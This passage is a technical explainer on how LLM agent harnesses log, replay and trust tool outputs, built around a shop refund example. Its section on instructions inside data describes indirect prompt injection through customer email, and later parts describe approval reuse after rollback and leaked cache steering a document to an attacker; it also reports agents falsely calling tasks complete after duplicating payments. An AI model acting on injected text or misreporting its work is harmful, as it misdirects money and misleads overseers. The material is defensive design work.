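# Tool outputs as records in LLM agent systems: storage, re-use and trust

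## How a tool's output becomes a record

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and generates more text, but it cannot look up an order, read a mailbox or send money on its own. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop, where it can call tools, such as a database query or a payment service, and read what they return. An ordinary program called the harness runs the tool calls, writes each output into a record and builds the prompt, which is the text the model reads. The model works from these records in later steps, so an error in a record, or a passage inserted by a stranger, can lead to a wrong action.

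Suppose a support worker at an online shop tells an agent to refund order 4417 if it arrived damaged. The agent has three tools: an order database that returns the order's details, including a price of $48.20; an email tool that returns text the customer wrote; and a payment tool that sends money. The instruction doesn't include the refund amount or the condition of the goods, so the agent has to get both from tool outputs.

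### One turn of the agent loop

The model itself never runs a tool. In the scheme that Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out for the company's Claude models, the model emits a structured request and other code does the work. For order 4417 the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the staff member's instruction and a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes.
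2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, the arguments (here the order number) and an identifier for this particular call.
3. The harness runs the database query and receives the tool result, meaning what the tool returns for that one call.
4. The harness appends a message containing the result and the call's identifier, then runs the model again on the whole conversation so far.
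5. The model either writes another call, perhaps to read the customer's email, or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

The identifier matters because a model can request several calls in one reply, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* recommends assuming that it will. Without identifiers, outputs that came back in a different order could be matched to the wrong calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows the same pairing in OpenAI's software agent Codex, where a call and its output share a `call_id`. Each round adds items to the end of the prompt without changing the earlier ones, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

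The model's only information about the order is the text that the harness appended at step 4, so it cannot distinguish an accurate result from an invented one in the same format. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and passes the output to the model before the developer receives the reply. The developer's records then contain Anthropic's account of what ran.

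### What a tool message contains

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard whose current version carries the date 2026-07-28. A program that offers tools is a server in the protocol's vocabulary, and the harness acts as its client. The harness sends a `tools/call` request and the server answers. Adapted to order 4417, the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a reply like this one:

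```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"order_id\": \"4417\", \"price_usd\": 48.20, \"delivery_note\": \"Leave with neighbour\"}"
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "order_id": "4417",
      "price_usd": 48.20,
      "delivery_note": "Leave with neighbour"
    },
    "isError": false
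  }
}
```

The `content` list holds text, images, audio, or links to files and other resources for the model to read. `structuredContent` holds the result as data that ordinary code can use without parsing prose. Servers that return structured content should also repeat it as text for older clients, but the two need not match word for word. In one of the specification's examples, the text is a sentence naming two users, while the structured part is a list that also gives their id numbers. A harness that keeps only one of the two may therefore lose information.

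The error flag, `isError`, is true when the tool reports a failure, such as a date out of range. False means only that the tool reported no failure. A server may also publish an output schema, which describes the shape of its structured results. The server must then conform to that schema, and clients should check that it does. Such a check would catch a price that arrived as a word, but it would let through a price of $4,820 even if that figure were wrong.

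The format also does not identify who wrote a piece of text. Optional annotations on content can specify its intended audience, its priority and when it was last modified, but not its author. The delivery note above, which the customer typed at checkout, appears beside the price with nothing to show that the customer wrote it.

The harness next copies the result into the format that the model's interface requires. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies a `tool_result` block with the call's identifier, inside a message with the role `user`. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, describes a separate role for tool messages. Under Anthropic's layout, the customer's email therefore enters the conversation in the same role as the staff member's instruction, and the block's type distinguishes the two.

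A developer who wants to find this result again in a month also needs a name for it, and the protocol's `id` is a poor choice because it pairs one request with one reply between harness and server. If the server replies that it needs more input, the harness must retry with a new `id`, so a single call by the model can produce two `id`s. The July 2026 release also removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so each request is now independent and the harness has to record which calls belonged to the same run.

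### The session log, the context window and long-term memory

A tool result can end up in three places, which differ in how long they last and what the model can see of them.

The session log is an append-only list of everything that happened in one run, and the harness keeps it outside the model's prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a log stored separately from the harness. The log survives if the harness crashes, and the harness can fetch any range of past events from it.

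The context window is the text the model can read at one step. Bolin defines its fixed size limit as the maximum number of tokens (the short pieces into which software cuts text for a model) that the model can use in one run, counting both input and output. A long job can involve hundreds of tool calls and exceed this limit. Harnesses then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context window with a shorter version, usually a summary. Anthropic notes that the removed messages can be recovered only if they have been stored. The harness may also reorganise or trim events from the log before sending them to the model. So the log may contain the full email about order 4417 while the context window contains one line about it, and an auditor who wants to know why the agent paid needs both.

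Long-term memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one run and reads in later runs. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) opens with a scenario that shows how these notes can mislead. An agent skims a half-finished thread, concludes that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves that conclusion without anyone checking it. Four days later, the agent looks up the customer in a new run. The memory store returns the note as a tool result with a record identifier and a timestamp, which makes the guess look like a looked-up fact even though nobody has learned anything new about the customer.

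### Fixed records and the questions to ask of them

A fixed record is a stored tool result that nobody edits afterwards. Later steps may read it, cite it or mark it as superseded. Suppose a database lookup returns a price of $48.20 at ten o'clock, and a colleague corrects the price to $45.00 at eleven. A second lookup then produces a second record. The harness marks the first as superseded but doesn't change its content, because $48.20 is the price the agent received at ten. Fixed records also let a harness replay a run, which means rebuilding the run's state from its log by using recorded results instead of calling the tools again.

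Keeping a record unchanged does not improve its original content. Three separate questions remain: whether the record is authentic, meaning that this tool really returned this output for this call; whether its content is true; and whether its text has the authority to direct the agent. A record can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

A customer lies to the agent in an email, saying that the goods arrived in pieces, and tells it to refund twice the price. The email tool's output is authentic because it is exactly what the customer wrote, but that doesn't make the statement true or give the customer the right to set the terms of the refund.

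A record can be true without being authentic or having authority over the agent. For example, a database query times out, and a faulty harness records the price from an earlier run as the new result. The price is still $48.20, so the content is correct. But the database did not return it for this call, and nobody has authorized the text of a database entry to direct the agent.

An entry in an agent's log can carry authority even if it is neither genuine nor accurate. Suppose the shop's manager, who may give the agent orders, pastes in a note formatted as a database result, saying that the payment company is offline and all refunds should be held until tomorrow. The database returned no such result, and the payment company is working normally. The manager is still entitled to order a hold, even for a bad reason.

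The example of the manager's note has to be contrived because a record normally gets its authority from its source. A harness that cannot determine where a text came from has little basis for treating the text as instructions. Authenticity and authority are separate questions, but it is often necessary to settle authenticity first.

Models cannot reliably spot an inauthentic record by reading it. Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 to give the colour code of a named item or abstain, and planted in the conversation a tool result that no tool had returned. The model gave the planted code in 11 of 12 trials when it was correct and in 14 of 24 when it was wrong. It abstained every time when no record named the item. Adding a wrapper with ten fields, one of which marked the record "unchecked", did not help. The model then gave 15 of 24 wrong codes and only 3 of 12 correct ones.

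In Bronder's experiments, a model adopted wrong codes from plain text as well as from tool results. The first two experiments had suggested that models defer to anything formatted as a tool result. The same claim in an earlier assistant message never led the model to a wrong code, while a repeat of the tool-result condition four days later did so in 7 of 24 trials. In the third experiment, Bronder announced two records in advance and put both in the final message, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result named the item and in all 60 when the plain text did. In a separate run, the model had a reliable tool for checking the code, used it in all 144 trials and answered correctly each time. These results come from one model on one artificial task, and it is reasonable for a model to use a record when it has no other.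 They still give a reason to establish authenticity in the harness, where code can compare a record with what the tool returned.

### Instructions inside the data

Authority becomes a security problem when an attacker can write what a tool returns. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content the agent will read through a tool, such as a web page, a calendar entry or an email, without needing to talk to the agent. In the refund case, the customer could add a passage, phrased as if it came from the shop's management, that tells the agent to make a larger payment or use a different bank account. The passage arrives in the same context window as the real instruction, and the attack succeeds if the model acts on the passage.

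The injected passage is meant to replace the staff member's decision with the customer's, whereas a lie about the damage supplies false data for a decision that the staff member did ask the agent to make. A shop can deal with the lie by asking for a photograph, but that doesn't stop the injection.

Under the *Model Spec*, tool outputs have no authority by default, and a model should ignore instructions in them unless someone of higher standing has delegated authority to them. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its production models do not yet fully reflect this intended behaviour.

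An agent can't ignore tool outputs, because a correct refund depends on them. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, separates what influenced an agent's action from what justified it: a false note in memory can cause an action without justifying it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) measured 29 legitimate decisions on privileged actions, from 25 tasks, and found that legitimate actions also rely heavily on tools. Evidence from the user's side dominated in 75.0% of the relevant cases when the user had supplied the value an action needed, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to fetch the value with a tool. The sample is small and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 to 94 percentage points, but the direction is consistent with the refund case. An alarm triggered whenever a tool result influenced a payment would also flag legitimate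 refunds.

### Who can write each field

A more useful test starts from provenance, information about where content came from and what it was derived from. For order 4417, this means asking who can set the value of each field.

| Tool | Field | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Price | Shop staff, through the catalogue |
| Order database | Delivery status | The courier |
| Order database | Delivery note | The customer, at checkout |
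| Email | Time received | The shop's mail server |
| Email | Sender's address | The sender, who can forge it unless the mail server checks |
| Email | Subject and body | Anyone who knows the shop's address |
| Payment | Status and reference number | The payment company |
| Payment | Memo | The agent, which may have copied it from the email |

How much to trust a result therefore depends on the field as well as the tool. A developer who marked the order database as trusted and the email tool as untrusted could safely rely on the price but not on the delivery note, where a customer can write an instruction to the agent as easily as in an email. The same problem is less obvious in the payment memo. If the agent copies a sentence from the email into the memo of its payment request, and the payment tool repeats the memo in its confirmation, the customer's words appear in a result attributed to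 the payment company.

It also matters what each field may be used for. The email has to count as evidence of whether the goods arrived damaged, because the staff member made the refund depend on that and the shop has no other evidence. It should not affect the amount, which comes from the price field, or which order is refunded. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments they already know. In its example, which is also a refund, if the program already has the order number, code should pass it directly to the payment function. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents any wording in the customer's email from switching the refund to another order. For values that do have to pass through the model, a harness can label them with their source and check the labels before making a payment.

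## Storing results in an append-only log and replaying them

Replaying a run from its session log is a form of event sourcing, a pattern that predates LLM agents. In event sourcing, a program stores every change to its state as an event in an append-only log. It computes the current state by applying the events in order, starting from an empty state. If a process crashes, a new one can therefore read the log and continue the run.

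For order 4417, the events are the staff member's instruction, each reply from the model, each tool call and each tool result. Suppose the harness crashes after it has logged the order's details and the customer's email. A second harness replays the logged events to rebuild the conversation, then asks the model for the next step. It doesn't query the database or open the mailbox again.

### The replay algorithm

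In the pseudocode below, `record` appends an event to the log and also applies it to the state.

```text
resume(run):
    state = empty
    for event in log(run), oldest first:
        state = apply(state, event)         # calls no tool and no model

    until state.finished:
        for call in state.latest_calls:
            get_result(call)
        record(ask_model(state.messages))   # may request new calls

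get_result(call):
    if the log has a result for call.id:
        return that result                  # completed: do not run again
    if the log has a "started" entry for call.id:
        return recover(call)                # outcome unknown
    record("started", call)
    result = run_tool(call)
    record("result", call.id, result)
    return result
```

The first loop applies the model's recorded replies along with the tool results, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt and querying it again might produce a different plan. Nakajima (2026) makes the same point in *The Log is the Agent*, where replaying an agent's recorded responses is reproducible even though running the agent is not. The `apply` function must also give the same output for the same input, so it can't read the clock or draw a random number.

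A completed call returns its recorded result even if the shop has since corrected the price, because the agent's logged decisions were based on the old price. To get the current price, the harness has to make a new call with a new identifier.

### Managed Agents

Anthropic's April 2026 post on Managed Agents also explains why the company moved the log out of the harness. The first design put the session log, the harness and the sandbox (where the agent runs code and edits files) in one container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. When a container failed, the session was lost. Stuck sessions were also hard to diagnose because a harness bug, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same in the event stream. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell in the container, which often held customer data.

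Anthropic then separated the three parts, so that each could fail or be replaced on its own. They communicate through a few calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool or a sandbox command and returns a string |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new container |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Appends an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness after the old one has failed |
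| `getSession(id)` | Gives the new harness the event log |
| `getEvents()` | Returns a chosen stretch of the log |

If the harness fails, a new one continues from the last event in the log. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude decides whether to try again in a fresh container. The log doesn't restore the old container's files. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service now saves a checkpoint of the container when a session goes idle, though the checkpoint can't include later changes.

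The separation also cut the median wait for the model's first token by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90%. The wait fell because the model can now start before a container exists, and sessions that don't need a container no longer wait for one. Neither of Anthropic's posts reports how often crashed sessions resume correctly.

### ActiveGraph and ESAA

Two research systems extend event sourcing by making the log the only authoritative record of an agent's state. They differ in what replaying the log rebuilds.

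Nakajima's ActiveGraph keeps its state as a graph of objects, such as documents and claims, with typed links between them. Small functions react to changes in the graph, call models or tools, and write new events. In a replay, these functions can run again with recorded responses instead of live ones. The runtime finds a recorded tool response by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, a short value computed from them. Two lookups of order 4417, at ten and at eleven, would have the same hash, so a harness that matched on it alone could return the wrong price. The pseudocode above therefore uses the call's identifier.

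ActiveGraph's strict mode compares the replayed events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. This exposes a function that reads the clock. A developer can also fork a run by copying its events up to some point and continuing under different settings. Changing step 150 of a 200-step run this way needs new model calls only from step 150 onwards.

In *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), the model can't write to the project. It submits a proposed change as structured data, and an ordinary program checks the proposal against a schema and a list of permitted actions. If the proposal passes, the program writes the files, logs the events and recomputes the project's task list. A verification command later replays the log and compares a hash of the result with the stored hash. ESAA's replay therefore rebuilds the project's status, while ActiveGraph's can also reproduce the responses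 the agent worked from. The hash comparison detects a task list that no longer matches the log. Detecting that someone has rewritten the log itself requires further measures such as hash chains, which a later section covers.

The case studies show that the bookkeeping works under easy conditions. ActiveGraph's example researches three companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave identical logs, but every response came from recordings shipped with the software, so no live tool was involved. ESAA's first case was a web page with nine tasks and 49 events. In its second, four agents worked on a clinical dashboard for about 15 hours and produced 86 events. ESAA's abstract reports that both succeeded, although only 31 of the dashboard's 50 tasks were done. The log held 30 completion events for those 31 tasks, which is a discrepancy because ESAA is supposed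 to derive its state from events.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) provides some evidence from real failures. The agent it describes, which also rebuilds its state from append-only files, ran for one operator over 23 days. Its supervising processes handled 714 model timeouts and several sub-agent crashes without manual help. Long histories take more work to replay. ActiveGraph replays even a million-event run in full, while Springdrift by default loads at most the last 30 days of records when it starts.

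### A crash between the payment and its log entry

A harness has to choose whether to log an action before or after performing it. The ESAA paper states that the system records an event before any irreversible effect, but its list of processing steps puts the file write first. With either order, a crash can make the log wrong. A harness that logs "refund paid" before paying may crash and leave a record of a payment that never happened, while one that pays first may crash before recording the payment. The pseudocode writes a "started" entry before the call and the result after it, so a "started" entry with no result identifies a call whose outcome is uncertain.

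In the refund case, the crash could go like this:

1. The model requests a payment of $48.20, and the harness logs that reply.
2. The harness logs "started" and sends the request.
3. The payment company pays the customer.
4. The harness crashes before it can log the confirmation.
5. A new harness replays the log and finds a "started" entry without a result.

The log would look the same if the harness had crashed just before sending the request, in which case the customer is still owed money, or if the request were still on its way. The log alone can't show which case applies, because it records only what the harness did and received.

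Before retrying a payment, an agent can ask the payment company whether the first attempt went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that such checks substantially reduced duplicate actions in a simulator with two workflows. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested when these checks are enough, using simulated services, nine models and 25,930 episodes. If the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. If the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56%, because the check found no payment, the agent sent a second request, and then both went through. When the network delivered a single request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of episodes, and the agent saw no error that might have prompted a check.

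Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Any policy that gets the refund paid within some time *T* when the first request is lost must send a second request by then. If the first request is only delayed, and executes after *T* plus the time a payment takes to show up in the company's records, every check before the second request gives the same answer as if the first had been lost. The policy therefore still sends the second request, and the customer is paid twice.

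Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a two-minute wait, the action took effect exactly once in 99% of Li's episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait achieved this in only 84% of episodes, and an episode took almost 50 minutes on average. The agent's own report is little help in finding the mistakes afterwards, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action.

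### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending $48.20 is not. An idempotency key makes the payment idempotent too. The harness attaches a unique string to the request, and the payment company stores that string with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the first outcome and sends no more money. Li's simulated billing service, modelled on the payment company Stripe, also rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed.

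The harness should generate the key and save it in the "started" entry before sending the request. After the crash above, `recover` then resends the request with the same key. If the first request never arrived, the company pays now. If the company has already paid, it returns the old confirmation. If the first request is still in transit, whichever copy arrives first causes the payment and the other has no effect. The harness can log the confirmation and continue without determining which case occurred.

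When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without further help. When agents retried requests that were still in transit, 432 retries reused the original key and none caused a duplicate. In 56 others, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates.

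Changing the key is a much bigger problem when a harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, because the model then writes the whole call again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by a reference number generated by the model. The model generated a new number after each restore, and the bank paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Setting the model's temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness but doesn't guarantee the same number, because rounding in the graphics processors can still change the output. A payee who runs another service that the agent uses can exploit this by crashing the agent with a malformed reply after the payment, then collecting again.

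Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated tool calls and related problems from 12 agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Claude Code. They found that none of these frameworks ensured, at the point where the agent calls a tool, that the call would execute only once.

When a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness should mark the outcome as unknown and, if a check can't resolve it, ask a person. In Li's tests, frontier models duplicated about 30% of the non-idempotent writes they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't. They tended to trust checks that returned out-of-date answers, whereas without a check they usually asked the human operator, who in this benchmark could see what had happened.

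### One approval, several payments

A key tied to one tool call protects against a retry by the harness, but not against a model that sees a timeout and requests the same refund in a new call, because the new call has a new identifier and so gets a new key. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often models repeat requests in this way. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. In 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time, and 58% of the time when the confirmation had been lost.

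Many systems use single-use tokens to limit approvals. This fails if the system issues a new token for each request, as the token baseline in the experiment did for all 4,036 repeated proposals. Each token was used only once, but a single user approval still covered several executions.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, keeps a durable record of the approval. The record identifies the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of executions allowed, which is one for the refund. If a second request arrives under the same confirmation, CapLease uses the existing record and allows no additional executions. Before the payment, the harness moves the record from "issued" to "prepared" and derives an idempotency key from it. After receiving confirmation of the payment with that key, the harness moves the record to "committed". If the harness crashes between these two steps, the harness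 that replaces it finds the "prepared" record and retries with the same key.

The design produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 runs in which the researchers killed and restarted processes, as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Duplicates occurred again in a control test with a service that ignored the key. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records and transitions gave the same protection, so the benefit comes from the stored state rather than from a special token. The system must also recognise when two differently written calls are equivalent. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

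*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter rule. The system must claim the approval before the first step that has an effect, and if it crashes after that point, the approval cannot be reused. This prevents a second refund, but someone still has to check whether the first one went out. CapLease can finish the job automatically, but it relies on the payment company to honour its key.

### What a rollback leaves behind

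Many harnesses let an operator return a run to an earlier point and continue from there. Deleting the later turns from the transcript does not undo what the agent did outside it. If the agent has already refunded an order, the customer keeps the money, and the agent loses the record that might have stopped it from issuing a second refund. A harness with an append-only log can instead record the rollback as a new event and leave the first refund visible.

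*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, distinguishes between restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing a completed outside action such as a payment. It calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers. Even a successful reversal is a second action with its own record. If the shop recovers a duplicate refund, it has still issued two refunds and recovered one.

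Rolling back an agent run can make a used approval valid again. In an audit of agent runtimes, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found five in which an approved action ran a second time after someone rolled the run back and resumed it. These runtimes recorded the approval's use in the same state that the rollback replaced. Zheng and colleagues tested deliberate reuse, in which an employee rewinds an agent to the moment after a manager's approval and uses the old token to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts worked when the server checked only the token's signature. A server that kept its own list of used tokens rejected every reuse. The record of used approvals therefore has to be stored where a rollback can't change it.

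An agent that works in a sandbox also depends on files and running programs that its transcript doesn't contain. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed agents once per task on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench that the agents could otherwise solve. Restoring only the conversation gave a correct result on 8–13% of tasks, and restoring the files as well raised this to 28–42%. On a set of code-repair tasks, where success depends mostly on the final patch, restoring the conversation and files gave a correct result every time.

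Wu and colleagues' checkpoint system, Crab, checks after each turn which files and processes have changed and saves only those, mostly while the agent waits for the model's next reply. Up to 87% of turns needed no checkpoint. If the agent's memory is older than the restored files, Crab gives the agent cached model replies until it has caught up, without repeating the actions. Crab recovered correctly on all tasks and kept running times within 1.9% of those without crashes.

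When an agent runs outside the sandbox and a crash interrupts one of its commands, Crab restores the sandbox and issues the command again. This is safe for local files because the restore returns them to their earlier state, but a command that had already contacted a payment company would contact it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that even a full checkpoint of the machine does not cover state outside it.

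To save time, model servers also keep a key/value (KV) cache, which holds the intermediate results a model has computed for text it has already read. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested what happens when an application deletes a rejected branch from its transcript but continues with the same cache. The agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient, but the rejected branch had named an attacker's address. In 25 of 63 audited decisions across seven open-weight models, the agent sent the document to the attacker, although the address was no longer anywhere in the text it received. It never did so with a cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript.

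Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three in none, with no clear relation to size. In some failures, the deleted text had only mentioned a recipient and contained no instruction. The effect also appeared in 25 of 45 cases when Zhang and Yang used LangGraph's own rollback feature, which restored the transcript correctly but does not control the cache. Adding an instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the failures to 14 of 45.

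In a refund agent, a bank account from a rejected email could therefore still affect a later payment, even though an auditor would find no trace of it in the prompt. The problem arises only if the application keeps a session's cache after the rollback. Servers such as vLLM are not affected because they reuse cached results only for text in the current request. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. An application that controls the cache can cut it back to the last accepted turn or rebuild it without disturbing other users' sessions.

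## Keeping the exact result: copies, references and caches

The session log keeps each tool result exactly, but the harness must still decide what the model sees of it in later steps. Suppose the order database returns the price of order 4417 along with hundreds of lines of courier scans and warehouse notes, and the agent needs the price ten steps later. The harness has four main options.

| Form | What the model reads | Main risk |
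|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The whole result, at every later step | High cost, and the price is hard to find among the scans |
| Truncated copy | The beginning, or the beginning and the end | The price may be in the missing part |
| Placeholder | A short notice that the harness has left out an old result | The model has only its own earlier comments to go on |
| Reference | A short name for a result stored outside the prompt | The model may never open the result |

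If the model reads a price and then requests a payment, it has to write the price out again, token by token. With a reference, it writes only the stored price's name, and the harness fills in the value.

### A wrapper that accepts references

Existing tools expect real values, so something has to translate. Labate, Azevedo and colleagues at IBM Research describe a way to do this without changing the tools in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025). They put a wrapper around each tool, and a call then goes like this:

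1. The model calls the wrapped tool with ordinary values, references or a mixture of the two.
2. The wrapper checks each argument. If the argument is a reference, the wrapper looks up the stored value and substitutes it.
3. The original tool runs on the real values.
4. The wrapper stores a large output in memory, under a path made from the tool's name and a unique identifier. If the output has several named fields, each field gets its own path.
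5. The model receives the path and a short explanation of how to use it.
6. If the user needs to see the content, the model calls a separate tool that retrieves it.

For order 4417, the model might receive the path `order_lookup-8c1f/price_usd` and put that in the amount field of the payment call. The wrapper would then send 48.20 to the payment tool.

In the first experiment, one tool computed a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers describing a molecule, and a second tool searched for molecules with similar grids. An ordinary agent failed after the first call because the 2,097,152 numbers far exceeded the model's input limit. With the wrapper, the agent finished in 34 seconds on average over 50 runs. Labate and colleagues report an average of 1,234 tokens, compared with an estimated 20.8 million for pasting in the grid. The difference is very large, although the lower figure can't include everything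 the model processed, since single model calls in the paper's sample trace used between 1,594 and 2,906 tokens.

The second experiment used a document that fitted in the context window. One tool extracted the text of a safety data sheet and another listed the ingredients. References reduced average token use from 6,411 to 842 and average time from 43 seconds to 11, probably because the model no longer had to write out the document as an argument for the second tool. The paper gives no error rates for either experiment, and both used a single model.

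Step 2 can fail if the model misspells a path, because a wrapper that treats every unrecognised argument as an ordinary value will pass the misspelled path to the tool. Giving references a distinct format is safer, because the harness can then reject any that don't exist.

### Passing program data by reference

The IBM wrapper lets a model pass a large result along, but the model can't easily inspect or change part of it. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes Nightjar, a system built on Python that lets the model do both. A programmer writes a prompt inside a Python program, and the model can read and change the program's variables by issuing small requests. The model receives lists, dictionaries and other changeable objects as references. It receives strings and numbers directly, so it would still see the price as text, but it can write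 code that uses the variable's name instead of retyping the price.

The paper's main example is a graph of which research papers cite which. One request is to record that paper 5 cites paper 14. A conventional program pastes the whole graph into the prompt and has the model write out the whole updated graph, while in Nightjar the model changes one entry. On a graph with 25 nodes and six such requests, Nightjar passed 83% of the tests, compared with 33% for the conventional program, but took 77 seconds instead of 31.

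The researchers then increased the size of the graph. Past 1,000 nodes, the copied graph no longer fit in the context window, so the conventional program couldn't answer any questions. Below 100 nodes, copying was generally faster and cheaper because the model received the whole graph in one call instead of fetching it piece by piece.

On a wider set of 25 programs, Nightjar scored 85% with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 78% for handwritten versions, but took about three times as long. With GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, it scored 40%, compared with 68% for the handwritten versions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to Nightjar relying heavily on the model's skill as an agent. Nightjar also lets the model run Python code, so these scores don't isolate the effect of references.

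### How copying errors add up

Suppose a stored value is wrong with probability *q*, and the model miscopies it with probability *e* each time it uses it. If there are *k* uses and the errors are independent, the chance that every use is right is:

```text
copied:       (1 − q) × (1 − e)^k
referenced:    1 − q
```

If *q* = 0.02, *e* = 0.01 and *k* = 20, the probability of no error is 0.98 × 0.99^20, or about 0.80, with copying and 0.98 with references. For a single use, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.98, so a reference helps little. After two uses, a copying error is about as likely as a wrong source.

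These rates are illustrative, and real ones depend heavily on the model and the data. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives two reasons why *e* is above zero. Training reduces a model's average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long output is perfect, and models often split a number into several tokens, any of which can be wrong. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to database records and include the version number they had just been shown. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number in 43.7% of its proposals and Llama-3.2-3B in 36.5%, while the Qwen and Gemma models copied it correctly.

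The formula also assumes that the model always copies from the original. If it copies from its own latest copy instead, the chance that every use is right stays the same, but an early mistake makes every later use wrong too.

References do not change *q*. If the catalogue price was wrong when the agent looked it up, all twenty uses will be wrong, though the harness can find them all by searching for the reference. A model can also choose the wrong reference, such as one for another order's price, so 0.98 is an upper limit. References also restrict what an attacker's text can change, which a later section covers.

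### When the model doesn't open the result

Keeping a long result out of the prompt can also make the agent less accurate. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 158 multiple-choice questions that required an agent to run PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the tool result, keeping only the beginning and end if it was longer than 100,000 characters. In the other, the harness returned a table of contents, and the agent could read any lines of the report.

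With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and by 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the second drop was not statistically significant on its own. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no detectable change.

PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers were able to rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and check whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and answered with it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often in both conditions, but they lost accuracy afterwards because of which copy of the value they read.

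In addition to its report, PHREEQC can write a second file with values that the agent has chosen, to more decimal places. The three GPT models left the report unopened in 42–60% of runs with the table of contents, and mostly read their own files instead. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, truncated the value to 2.750 instead of rounding it, and so chose a wrong option. When rounding and truncating led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated one in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

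To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues took 131 runs in which GPT-5.2 had just finished its first successful simulation and continued each one both with the pasted report and with the table of contents. The model answered 71.2% correctly with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

Telling the models to answer from the report removed most of the problem, but telling them to round correctly didn't help. With the instruction to answer from the report, GPT-5.2 always opened it, GPT-5.1 skipped it in under 2% of runs, and both answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value. Pasting in every report that fit, and using the table of contents only for the rest, also removed most of the problem.

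The loss was large partly because the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. The last digit also matters in payments. If one record has a price of $48.20 and another has the unrounded currency conversion, 48.1975, an agent that truncates the unrounded value to cents will refund $48.19. When a harness stores several versions of a value, it should label the one the model should use.

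### Placeholders for old results

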